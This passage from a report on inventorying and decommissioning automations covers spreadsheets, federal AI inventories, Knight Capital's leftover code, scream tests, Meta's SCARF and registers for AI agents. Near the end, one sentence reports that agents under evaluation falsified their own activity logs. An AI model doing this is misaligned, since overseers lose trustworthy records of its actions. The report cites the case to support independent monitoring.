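The bank's executives changed during the project, support for central management of these applications disappeared, and the bank suspended the work. Managers had agreed that they owned the risks of their applications, but somebody still had to maintain the joint inventory, organize training and choose control software. Neither operational risk nor IT, the obvious candidates, wanted the job. IT would have run the software, but nobody had settled who would be in charge of it or pay for it.

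Support had been limited even before the executives changed. The steering committee agreed that bus drivers should need a stricter license than car drivers because their work carries more risk, but it was uncomfortable with requiring people who ran critical spreadsheets to pass a test.

Chambers and Hamill concluded that finding the applications and reducing their risks were difficult, but that the main difficulty was getting an organization to agree on how to manage them. Their project is good evidence that a lack of coordination can stop the other work. It is weaker evidence that coordination is harder than the other two tasks, because the team did not finish either of them. They did not know how many critical applications the inventory had missed, and they had improved only a few of those it contained, so they might later have failed at either task. Because they ran the project themselves,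 they may also have been more inclined to blame a lack of support than their own method.

The three difficulties are also partly related. Some applications were missing from every list because they had no owner, and the project ended because nobody would take responsibility for it.

For comparison, *Transforming Critical Spreadsheets into Web Applications at Zurich Financial* (Dewhurst, 2010) describes how the insurer Zurich took control of spreadsheets that its actuaries had built to price insurance. Zurich kept a master copy of each spreadsheet on a server, and staff could use it only through a web page. Actuaries sent any new version to an administrator, who usually published it within minutes. Converting a spreadsheet took between a few hours and two days and required only minor changes, such as removing pop-up messages. The scheme cost about $1,000 per user.

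Dewhurst worked for the company that supplied the software and reported no error rates, so the account may be too favorable. It does support the view that coordination matters, since Zurich had a strict process and an administrator to run it. But it also shows that some spreadsheets are much easier to control than the one that compared trades with the ledger. A pricing spreadsheet calculates a price from facts about a customer, and nobody needs to edit the result halfway through. The software could not handle spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, so it would have been less useful where files fed into one another. It also gave everyone the same version, which prevents confusion but would spread an actuary's mistake to every user at once. Zurich already knew which spreadsheets it wanted to convert, so its experience doesn't show whether critical spreadsheets are easy to find.

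### What financial supervisors ask firms to list

In 2009, Croll wanted regulators to require everyone in the financial system to find, assess, test and control their spreadsheets, once someone had shown that such control was possible. Croll knew of no public evidence that control software stayed effective over long periods.

Supervisors have since paid more attention to inventories, but mostly those of models. A model here is a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as value at risk. US guidance from 2011 said that banks should keep information on models they were using or developing or had recently retired. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued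 a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI. Following a presidential order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" in the framework.

Britain's main document is the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), which took effect in May 2024. The European Union has a broader law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

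| Source | What firms list | End-user applications | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, Federal Reserve | Models in use or under development | Leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules | Leaves them out |
| US examiners' framework, OCC | AI uses, if the bank chooses | Covers those that use AI | Covers them |
| SS1/23, Prudential Regulation Authority | Models in use, under development or decommissioned | Expects documented controls, but a place on the inventory only for models | Has no separate category for them |
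| DORA | Information and technology that support business functions, with their dependencies | Appears to cover them as software | Appears to cover them as software |

Only DORA legally requires an inventory. The US guidance describes one as "common industry practice". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or behaves unsafely.

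Whether a spreadsheet belongs on a US bank's model inventory depends on what it calculates. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would qualify even though it ran on Excel. The spreadsheet that compared trades with the ledger would not, because it only matched records, even though the bank relied on it to find mistakes in its accounts. Britain's SS1/23 would probably exclude that spreadsheet too, but says the bank should have clear, documented controls over it. It also says firms should consider managing a set of fixed rules partly like a model if the rules are complex and strongly affect business decisions.

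The US guidance sensibly suggests that a bank may still list a model it considers unimportant and watch for circumstances that could make it important. This would suit the invoice agent well, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin accompanying the guidance, announced that the regulators would ask for information about how banks use these systems, though The Daily Record (2026) pointed out that such a request imposes no new rules.

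The examiners' framework comes closer to the kind of inventory an agent needs. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. The inventory may also link these limits to the agent's owner, its monitoring and the plan for keeping work going if it fails, but none of this is required. The OCC also rejects technical sophistication as a guide to risk, much as Chambers and Hamill did in 2008. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

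Britain's rules are less clear about agents. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) allows a model's output to be text as well as numbers, so a bank could reasonably count an agent as a model. But its summary mentions AI only as far as it bears on the use of models in general, and its principles apply only to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These details come from the 2023 text, and by August 2026 a notice on its rulebook page showed that the authority had updated it.

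Outsiders can learn little about whether firms comply. Under SS1/23, a firm assesses itself at least once a year and reports the results to its board, but it sends them to the authority only on request. A self-assessment can show whether the listed models have owners and controls, but it is much less likely to find a spreadsheet that every manager believes belongs to someone else.

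## The US government's inventory of AI uses

Banks keep their inventories largely private, but civilian US government agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. Anyone can therefore look for gaps and compare one year with the next. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries and shows which are pilots.

President Donald Trump ordered agencies to compile the first lists of their AI uses in December 2020, in Executive Order 13960. Congress made the lists a legal requirement in 2022 through the Advancing American AI Act, and OMB, the White House's budget office, decides what agencies must report. A memorandum that OMB issued in March under President Joe Biden, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, also required safeguards for riskier uses. If AI could affect people's rights or safety, an agency had until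 December 1, 2024 to test it, assess its effects, arrange an independent review and start monitoring it, or else stop using it.

In April 2025, after Trump had returned to office, OMB replaced the first memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It kept the inventory and many of the safeguards but merged the two risk categories into one, called "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to public services. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the new safeguards in place.

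### What an entry contains

Under OMB's instructions for 2025, each entry lists the name of the use, the office responsible, the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, and whether the agency bought or built it. It also includes a contact address and the date the use became operational or the pilot began. The agency assigns each use to one of four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency must answer nine more questions about safeguards, such as whether anyone tested the system and whether people can appeal. A retired use appears once more, in the next inventory. The agency can then drop it but must never reuse its identification number.

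The inventory does not require agencies to state when a pilot should end, who relies on the output, or what would happen if the system stopped. The high-impact label does not provide this information, because it is based on effects on the public rather than the agency's own dependence on the system. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-impact at a federal agency, even if the agency could not pay its suppliers on time without it.

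The invoice agent might not even have its own entry. Agencies can declare 20 common uses of commercial AI together, without a separate entry for each. These uses include sorting incoming email, drafting documents and generating code. An agency that had declared email sorting this way might not think to add an entry for it when the results began to feed into payments.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, so it would not have listed the military's use of Claude. It also leaves out national security systems at other agencies and most research, unless it is meant to produce something the agency will use. The Defense Department keeps its own count, which stood at 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

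### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the civilian inventories for 2022. Of the 23 agencies it reviewed, 20 had submitted an inventory, with 1,241 uses in total. Only five inventories were complete and accurate, and the other 15 had several kinds of error.

| Error | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 uses had no stage |
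| A stage that was not among the official choices | 9 | 151 uses |
| Research that did not belong in the inventory | 9 | 277 uses |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | Eight uses had matching names and summaries |
| Uses that were not AI | 2 | The State Department later removed 15 |

About 40% of the uses therefore had no valid stage, partly because the form offered only "planned" and three lengths of time in production, so no option suited a pilot. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who had entered "FDA approved" as a stage, told GAO that the choices did not fit their uses. State Department officials said they had included research projects because they expected the projects to go into use eventually.

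GAO compared the inventories with the instructions, tested the data for obvious errors and questioned officials. These checks can find a blank field or a duplicate, but they are unlikely to find a system that nobody listed. The bank's survey of its managers had the same weakness. An earlier review suggests that such omissions were likely. In 2021, GAO found that 20 agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and that most of them did not track which non-federal systems their employees used. It recommended that 13 agencies start tracking this use, and 10 had done so by November 2023.

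The entries have improved in at least one department. In 2024, GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory. By February 2026, it had found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. But the article points out that the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools work.

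The Small Business Administration told GAO in the 2023 review that it had no AI uses. Three years later, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general was calling for better classification of its high-impact uses. The agency may have started using AI after the review, but an inventory that lists no uses needs rechecking as much as any other.

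### Totals and trends

The main independent analysis of the recent inventories is *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington research institute. The table combines Brookings' figures with GAO's count for 2022.

| Inventory | Uses reported | Uses in the riskier category |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 | No figure |
| 2023 | 710 | No figure |
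| 2024 | About 2,130 | 351 (16.5%), "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 (12.3%), "high-impact" |

GAO's count for 2022 included 353 uses that agencies had not cleared for publication, as well as the research projects that did not belong in the inventory, so the fall in 2023 does not mean that agencies gave up AI. The size of the growth in 2025 is uncertain. Brookings put it at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105% because it started from an earlier count of 1,757 for 2024.

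The totals depend heavily on what agencies choose to include, as NASA's figures show. NASA listed 390 uses in 2022, when GAO faulted it for including research. It listed 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman said NASA's actual use had not changed much and the agency had begun to include research and development again, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's apparent growth in 2025.

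*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data, breaks the 2025 entries down by stage:

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |

These counts add up to 3,273, which leaves 338 entries unexplained. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 deployed and pilot uses combined, exactly 338 more than the table does. The missing entries are therefore probably pilots or deployed uses that the reconstruction failed to classify. Pilots make up between 12% and 22% of the inventory, depending on how many of the missing entries are pilots.

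The 314 retirements are encouraging because they show that agencies do end projects. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous inventory, so agencies ended about 15% of the uses they had listed in 2024. However, the definition also covers projects abandoned during development, which are much easier to end than systems people rely on.

The inventory can also help when a supplier becomes unavailable. When civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, anyone could search the inventory to find where it was used. Government Executive found 25 mentions, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The true number of uses is probably higher, since Brookings found that most entries gave no details of how the system was developed.

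Information about safeguards is also scarce. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required answers. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 445 high-impact uses. Each question about safeguards is blank for about 71% of them, and only 16 report an established appeal process. The 71% includes pilots and uses still in development, which did not have to answer, so Brookings' figure is the better measure. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped a safeguard, and agencies had to submit their inventories more than three months before the deadline for implementing the safeguards.

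### Following one use from year to year

Following each federal AI pilot through successive inventories would be the simplest way to learn what happens to it. Identification numbers should make this easy, but some agencies do not maintain them, and OMB left them out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. If an office renames "Claims Assistant Pilot" as "Claims Assistant", a researcher who matches entries by name may conclude that one use ended and another began.

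Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 total, across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Some of the rest had presumably ended, and others may have changed names. Brookings compared the matched uses' risk labels but not their stages, so its results cannot show how many pilots became operational.

The labels were fairly stable. Of the 207 matched uses that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. One of the 32 used machine learning to sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses became high-impact for the first time.

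### When a pilot may skip the safeguards

The first memorandum, M-24-10, had no general exemption for pilots. An agency could skip the safeguards while evaluating a potential purchase or testing a system under controlled conditions, but real-world use generally required them. OMB encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards.

Since April 2025, OMB has exempted a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it meets four conditions:

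1. It is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can choose whether to take part and can leave, and they get enough notice to make an informed decision.
4. The agency applies the minimum safeguards where practicable.

There are good reasons for this exemption. Suppose an agency wants 20 caseworkers to spend three months trying a tool that recommends which benefit claims to approve. Under the full rules, it would first have to write an impact assessment, find an independent reviewer, train the caseworkers and arrange for appeals, which could take longer than the trial. The assessment must also estimate the tool's benefits, which are hard to know until somebody has used it. Officials who had successfully expanded pilots told Brookings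 that having a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment had helped a lot.

If the tool works and the caseworkers want to keep it after the three months, their manager can declare it deployed, which means completing all the safeguards, or ask to extend the pilot. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. At an agency that handles a million claims a year, even a pilot that covers 5% of them would affect 50,000.

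A pilot also faces fewer checks than a waiver, the other main way to avoid a safeguard. A chief AI officer who waives a safeguard for a high-impact use must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum requires none of this for a pilot's certification and sets no expiry date for it.

OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact uses for changes in context, which could reveal that a tool meant for 20 caseworkers now serves 200. But this monitoring is one of the safeguards a pilot may skip, even though it would be especially useful for a growing pilot.

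The incentive to keep calling something a pilot has limits. It applies only to high-impact uses, about an eighth of the inventory, because only they require the safeguards that a pilot can avoid. A chief AI officer can also refuse to certify a pilot. Some managers may prefer to report a deployed system because the White House wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Whether agencies keep the label to avoid the rules

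Brookings reports no case of an agency prolonging a pilot to avoid the safeguards, though it was studying AI adoption in general. The exemption for pilots has also been an advantage only since April 2026, the deadline for agencies to apply the new safeguards to their deployed uses.

The Justice Department's inventory is slight evidence against widespread misuse of the pilot label there. According to MeriTalk, law enforcement accounts for about 62% of the department's deployed uses, while most of its pilots and planned uses are for administration and IT. If the department were using the label to shield its most sensitive systems, its pilots would probably include more law enforcement tools. But an individual important pilot that had run for too long would not show up in these proportions.

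There is better evidence that agencies change the high-impact label. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline and in some cases removed the label. The 2025 inventory also includes 110 uses that fall into categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, but that agencies decided were not. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called that test "extremely narrow". Some of these decisions may have been correct, since a deadline gives agencies a reason to review their entries carefully.

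Agencies also apply the test differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept uses in it even though their output was not the sole basis. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

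An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little need to prolong a pilot. If it can argue that a person makes the final decision, it can remove the high-impact label and deploy the system without the safeguards. OMB could use the information it already collects to list every high-impact pilot that began more than a year ago and ask the agencies why these are still pilots.

### The British standard

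Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments since 2024, is narrower than the American inventory because it requires records only for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. An internal tool such as the invoice agent would usually not need one. Each British record identifies the senior official responsible for the tool, while an American entry needs only a contact address. The British standard also covers complex algorithms that are not AI, whereas the American definition of AI excludes software robots that only follow rules people have written, however much an agency depends on them.

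## Switching old automations off

When a US agency marks an AI use as retired, the inventory entry shows that staff have stopped using it, but not whether anyone removed its code, data and access. In a full decommissioning, that removal comes after someone has found out who depends on the system, moved them to something else and stopped it. This step is easy to skip because a stopped system usually causes no visible trouble. The trading firm Knight Capital left a retired feature on its servers for nine years before it did harm.

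### Knight Capital's old code

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's software sent US stock markets millions of orders that no customer had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued this order to settle its case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

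The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function earlier in the program, which disconnected it from Power Peg, and did not retest Power Peg.

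In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. From July 27 Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required it.

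When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

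Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, close to the figure Sculley and colleagues gave. But the 45 minutes was the time Knight took to build up the positions, and the SEC describes Power Peg as a feature Knight had used and then retired, not as an experiment.

The leftover Power Peg code was harmless until something called it, and a single flag was enough to start it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found safer leftovers in the published code of the social network X, where three pipelines from 2023 remain but nothing in the current system appears to reach them. Their main danger is that an auditor may mistake them for working parts.

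Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update that reused its flag. One server missed the update, so it kept the old code and received orders that activated that code. With a new flag, the old code would probably have ignored the orders. According to the SEC, a simple double check of the installation could have prevented the event.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no control automatically stopped trading when the account passed that limit. The technology team then made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept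 arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, missing a server would still have been a mistake, but that server could not have run Power Peg. Deletion would have prevented this disaster, and better controls would have limited many others. The router did not compare the orders leaving it with those entering it, a check similar to comparing the invoices in a mailbox with the rows in a table. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look broadly at whether others could send wrong orders.

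Knight's regular reviews did not consider unused code on the servers either. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), much less than its trading loss.

### Access left over from retired software robots

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, uses software bots to copy data, fill in forms and send emails. The bots follow fixed rules and use no language model, but like AI agents, they log into other systems to do office work. By December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and had retired 24.

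GSA's Office of Inspector General has published two audits of these bots. The first, from November 2023, found that GSA could not support its claim that bots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year. GSA has since taken appropriate corrective action, according to the office's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*. The second audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (August 2024), covered access and security.

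Each bot had custodians, who ran it, and developers, who designed it, and both had access to the bot and the systems and data it used. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, and GSA failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of them. Eight still had access when the auditors checked. Seven custodians of a bot that handled personal information such as social security numbers kept their access for almost ten months after it was retired. The program's director said that GSA had not removed the 13 developers' access to any retired bot, and that when the program began, nobody had considered how to decommission bots.

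GSA had also failed to follow its own rules for bots that were still running.

| Control | What GSA's policy required | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | A warning if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than authorized | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly log reviews | Custodians check their bots' activity logs for errors | Custodians never had access to the logs |
| Annual reviews | A review of each bot before approving it for continued use | GSA did not complete them |
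| System security plans | A list of the bots that use each system, and the data they move | None of 16 plans complied, and seven did not mention bots |

Program staff told the auditors that many of these requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA dropped the three kinds of monitoring and review from its policy and reduced the rule about security plans to "suggested actions". People could not realistically check logs they could not open, but GSA could have given them access. The annual review had also been the natural time to ask whether anyone still needed a bot.

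GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer agreed with all the recommendations but not entirely with the finding. They replied that the policy changes had kept the bots secure, and that GSA's controls made it technically impossible for a bot to wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. They also pointed out that the 14-day rule only required someone to notify the account managers, and that GSA switched retired bots off promptly, which reduced the risk. But they acknowledged that GSA needed to improve how it removed access, and promised to restore the rule about security plans.

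The point about the 14 days is fair, and it makes "55 of 56" a harsher measure than the rule, but it does not excuse a ten-month delay. Switching off a bot also does not remove people's access to the data it used. The auditors did not report any misuse of this access, but they stood by their finding. GSA had introduced a 30-day process for custodians in June 2023, but it did not cover developers.

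### Planned outages at Google

Access lists show who can use a system, but not who relies on it. Google dealt with hidden reliance on one of its internal services by deliberately switching it off.

Chubby is a Google service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them is in charge, and stores small files that they share. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, an early account of its design, reported that Google's developers tended to treat it as if it were always available. Chubby typically took seconds to switch to a new main server, but each switch made one team's system start recovery procedures on hundreds of machines that lasted tens of minutes. Google responded at the time by reviewing teams' plans, supplying code that shielded programs from Chubby's failures, and studying each outage afterwards. But developers often could not predict how the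 use of their own services would grow.

Google later added planned outages, according to its *Service Level Objectives*. The engineers set an availability target for Chubby, and if real failures have not brought it below the target in a given quarter, they take it down deliberately. A target of 99.9%, for example, would allow about 130 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. Any team that depends on Chubby never failing then finds out within months, while the people who made that choice probably still remember it. Google reports that the outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after teams add them, but doesn't say how many.

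If accounts had paused the invoice agent for one announced morning each quarter, the finance analyst would have had a good chance of learning in the autumn that the payment report depended on it.

Such tests can go wrong. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their first method of restoring access failed because nobody had tested it. They restored access within an hour using another method they had tried before. Google now requires thorough testing of the restoration method before tests of this size. An outage test also needs experts on duty, users who know whom to call, and somebody with the authority to end it early.

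### The scream test at Microsoft

When Microsoft began moving its computing to the cloud, it had no good list of its servers and often did not know who owned them. Asking owners did not help much, because they typically said they needed the server. So engineers decided which servers to remove by using a "scream test", switching a server off and waiting to see who complained.

Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) describes a gradual version. Software first measured how hard each server was working, and engineers picked out those that did little. The test then usually took four weeks, one for each stage:

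1. Anyone who logged on saw a message asking them to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarted every four hours.
3. Everything on the server stopped working.
4. The team asked for permission to decommission it.

The engineers could start or reverse a stage quickly by moving the server to another administrative group. They also exempted machines meant to sit idle, such as those kept in case of disaster.

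In seven months the team put 15,000 servers through this process and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. The wider program retired 7,000 servers. These are good results for an organization that did not know who owned which servers, though a response does not mean that the person who replied needed the server. The other 2% would be about 300 servers. Microsoft does not report how many of its retirements turned out to be mistakes.

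Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) calls the scream test crude. About 15% of the machines turned out to be unused. Microsoft now keeps better records of who owns each machine and checks every six months whether anyone still needs it.

### The quarterly job

Like a short model outage, a scream test can miss jobs that seldom run. Suppose the finance department also uses the invoice agent's table one day each quarter to prepare a report of overdue supplier bills for the company's auditors. In February the company switches the agent off and hides the table for a week. Nobody complains, so the company deletes both, and the report fails in April.

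A quarter has about 91 days, so a one-week outage at a random time has about an 8% chance of including the day of a quarterly report. A system administrator writing for Red Hat, a software company, describes a two-week test used at two employers, which raises the chance to about 15%. For a yearly job, a one-week test has about a 2% chance. Microsoft's four-week process also provides less than four weeks of full testing, because the server stops completely only in the third week.

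Low activity is misleading for the same reason. Microsoft found that some machines were needed only a few days a month or at busy times of year. The Oregon hospital's flu vaccine reminder would have looked unused every summer.

Leaving the system off for a whole quarter would reveal that the report depends on it, but the report would fail just when finance needs the figures. It is better to ask finance to run the report once during the test. Before the test, the company can also check more than a year of access records, which should show the last few times somebody opened the table.

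Some systems that use the table would not report an error if it were unavailable during the test. The payment report from the earlier example skips missing rows without any error, and an AI agent that cannot open the table may use an older copy instead. Whoever runs the test therefore has to check the output of the systems that depend on the table, as well as wait for complaints.

### Automated removal at Meta

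Meta measures use directly. Its *Automating product deprecation* (2023) introduces SCARF, a removal system that looks for unused code and data.

For each type of stored data, SCARF searches the company's code for references and counts how often live systems read the data, ignoring backups. If it finds no use, it opens a ticket for the team responsible and waits for objections. Before deleting the data, it blocks all reading and writing for a while, so that anything still using the data gets an error. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) adds that SCARF does not wait for the team to acknowledge the ticket, because requiring approval for every deletion would be too slow. In one year it removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems.

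Meta's SCARF finds unused code by combining a map of which parts call which others with records of what actually runs, then proposes deleting it. An earlier version examined each piece separately, so it could miss two abandoned pieces that called each other. Analyzing the whole map increased the code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%. *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines over five years, in over 370,000 changes. The average change removed about 270 lines, few enough for an engineer to review, although in some programming languages SCARF makes changes without a reviewer. The yearly rate is uncertain because the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines for the last year alone.

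Google has a similar tool, which proposes over 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of all Google's C++ code (Norman, 2023). People still do some of the work by hand. At Meta, over 14% of code changes are explicitly meant to improve existing code, and developers earn badges for them, according to *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025).

Finding unused code like Power Peg requires records of what runs. A search of Knight's code would have shown that the router could still call Power Peg, which looks like a reason to keep it. Only usage records would have shown that nothing had called it for years.

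The method is safe only if the company can see nearly all the ways its systems use code and data. Meta admits that SCARF has sometimes deleted code still in use because its analysis did not recognize how other code called it, and that some of these deletions reached live systems. The temporary block and the backups limit the harm from wrongly deleting data. Automated deletion also needs a limit on how much it can remove at once. In another accident Google describes, a program for retiring servers received an empty list, which the database treated as every machine in a class of small installations around the world. The program sent them all to have their disks wiped, and engineers needed three days to restore most of the capacity.

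An automation can also be used without being needed. SCARF would still detect activity from the orphaned invoice agent, for example. Meta treats such cases as business decisions. If something Meta wants to retire still gets one request a day, an engineer decides whether to delete it anyway. For internal tools, SCARF can help identify each user so that somebody can ask whether they still need it.

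AI agents can now do part of this work. *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash removes old feature flags. DoorDash had over 60,000 flags, more than a thousand of them out of date, and removing each outdated flag took an engineer one to two hours. Agents now prepare the change and an engineer confirms it. DoorDash creates about 2,300 new flags a month, so its backlog would otherwise keep growing.

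### A decommissioning procedure

The procedure below combines the precautions from these cases, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes there is time to plan. There wasn't when Claude was forcibly removed from the Pentagon, because the deadline was set before the planning. If an automation is doing harm, staff should stop it and suspend its access immediately, then work through the rest of the procedure. Giving an automation an expiry date would give them a reason to start before anything goes wrong.

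1. Name one person to run the retirement and another to check it. List the automation's code, instructions, schedule, data and copies, and every login, key and permission that it or its operators use.
2. Look for users, including undeclared consumers. Search code and reports for references, read at least 13 months of access records so that yearly jobs show up, and ask the people who appear in them.
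3. Move each user to a replacement, or get a manager to accept the loss. Ask them to run their quarterly and yearly jobs once without the old system.
4. Test how to switch the automation back on, and check what else that would restart. Knight's attempt to go back started the faulty code on seven more servers.
5. Announce a date, then switch the automation off without deleting it. Suspend its credentials at the same time, which also reveals anything else that uses them. Watch for errors and missing output as well as complaints.
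6. When the test ends, delete the automation's accounts, keys and tokens, and remove any access that builders and operators held only because of it. Set a deadline for this and record when it happens. The invoice agent used the clerk's own login, so the company should cancel the online service's permission to use the mailbox, change the password, and end the clerk's access to the mailbox, but keep the clerk's account. If a late user appears, the company can issue new credentials.
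7. Make a backup, then delete the code and after it the data, because code that is still running may create the data again. Start with the programs that call others. Have the second person check every server and copy, and do not reuse old flags.
8. Mark the automation as retired in the inventory, with the location of the backup and the date to delete it. That date should fall after the next yearly job would have run, unless the law requires the company to delete the data sooner or keep it longer.

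## Proposed registers, owners and expiry dates for AI agents

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a register that gives every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless somebody decides to keep it. The paper compares this arrangement to a power of attorney, which is a written, limited and revocable grant of control to a named person.

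The invoice agent's entry might have listed its purpose as "copy supplier, amount and due date from new invoices into a table, to save typing". The limit on permissions would have required the agent to use a separate account from the first day, instead of the clerk's login. If the entry had expired every three months, the clerk would probably have renewed it in the summer without much thought. The next renewal request would have reached the clerk in the sales department, who no longer needed the agent and would have had to ask who did. But the entry would not have mentioned the finance analyst's payment report.

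The paper also recommends that the system monitoring an agent, never the agent itself, record what the agent did. It notes that agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in 2026.

### Declaring agents or discovering them

A register of this kind relies on people to fill it in. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who build software for controlling agents at Aurite AI, expect that many will not. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, they argue that people will skip any registration step required before an agent can act, or find it so slow that they run the agent outside the system. They write that the set of agents in a company is "not a list somebody maintains; it is a fact to be measured".

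To measure it, they would compare the code that creates agents, records of what is running, and the credentials that the company has issued. These sources will disagree, and the differences are useful. An agent that exists in code but never runs is harmless, but a program that is running with a credential and appears in nobody's code needs investigating. In the invoice example, the company's email system would probably list the online service as having permission to read the accounts mailbox. If the register had no matching entry, somebody could have asked the clerk about it in March.

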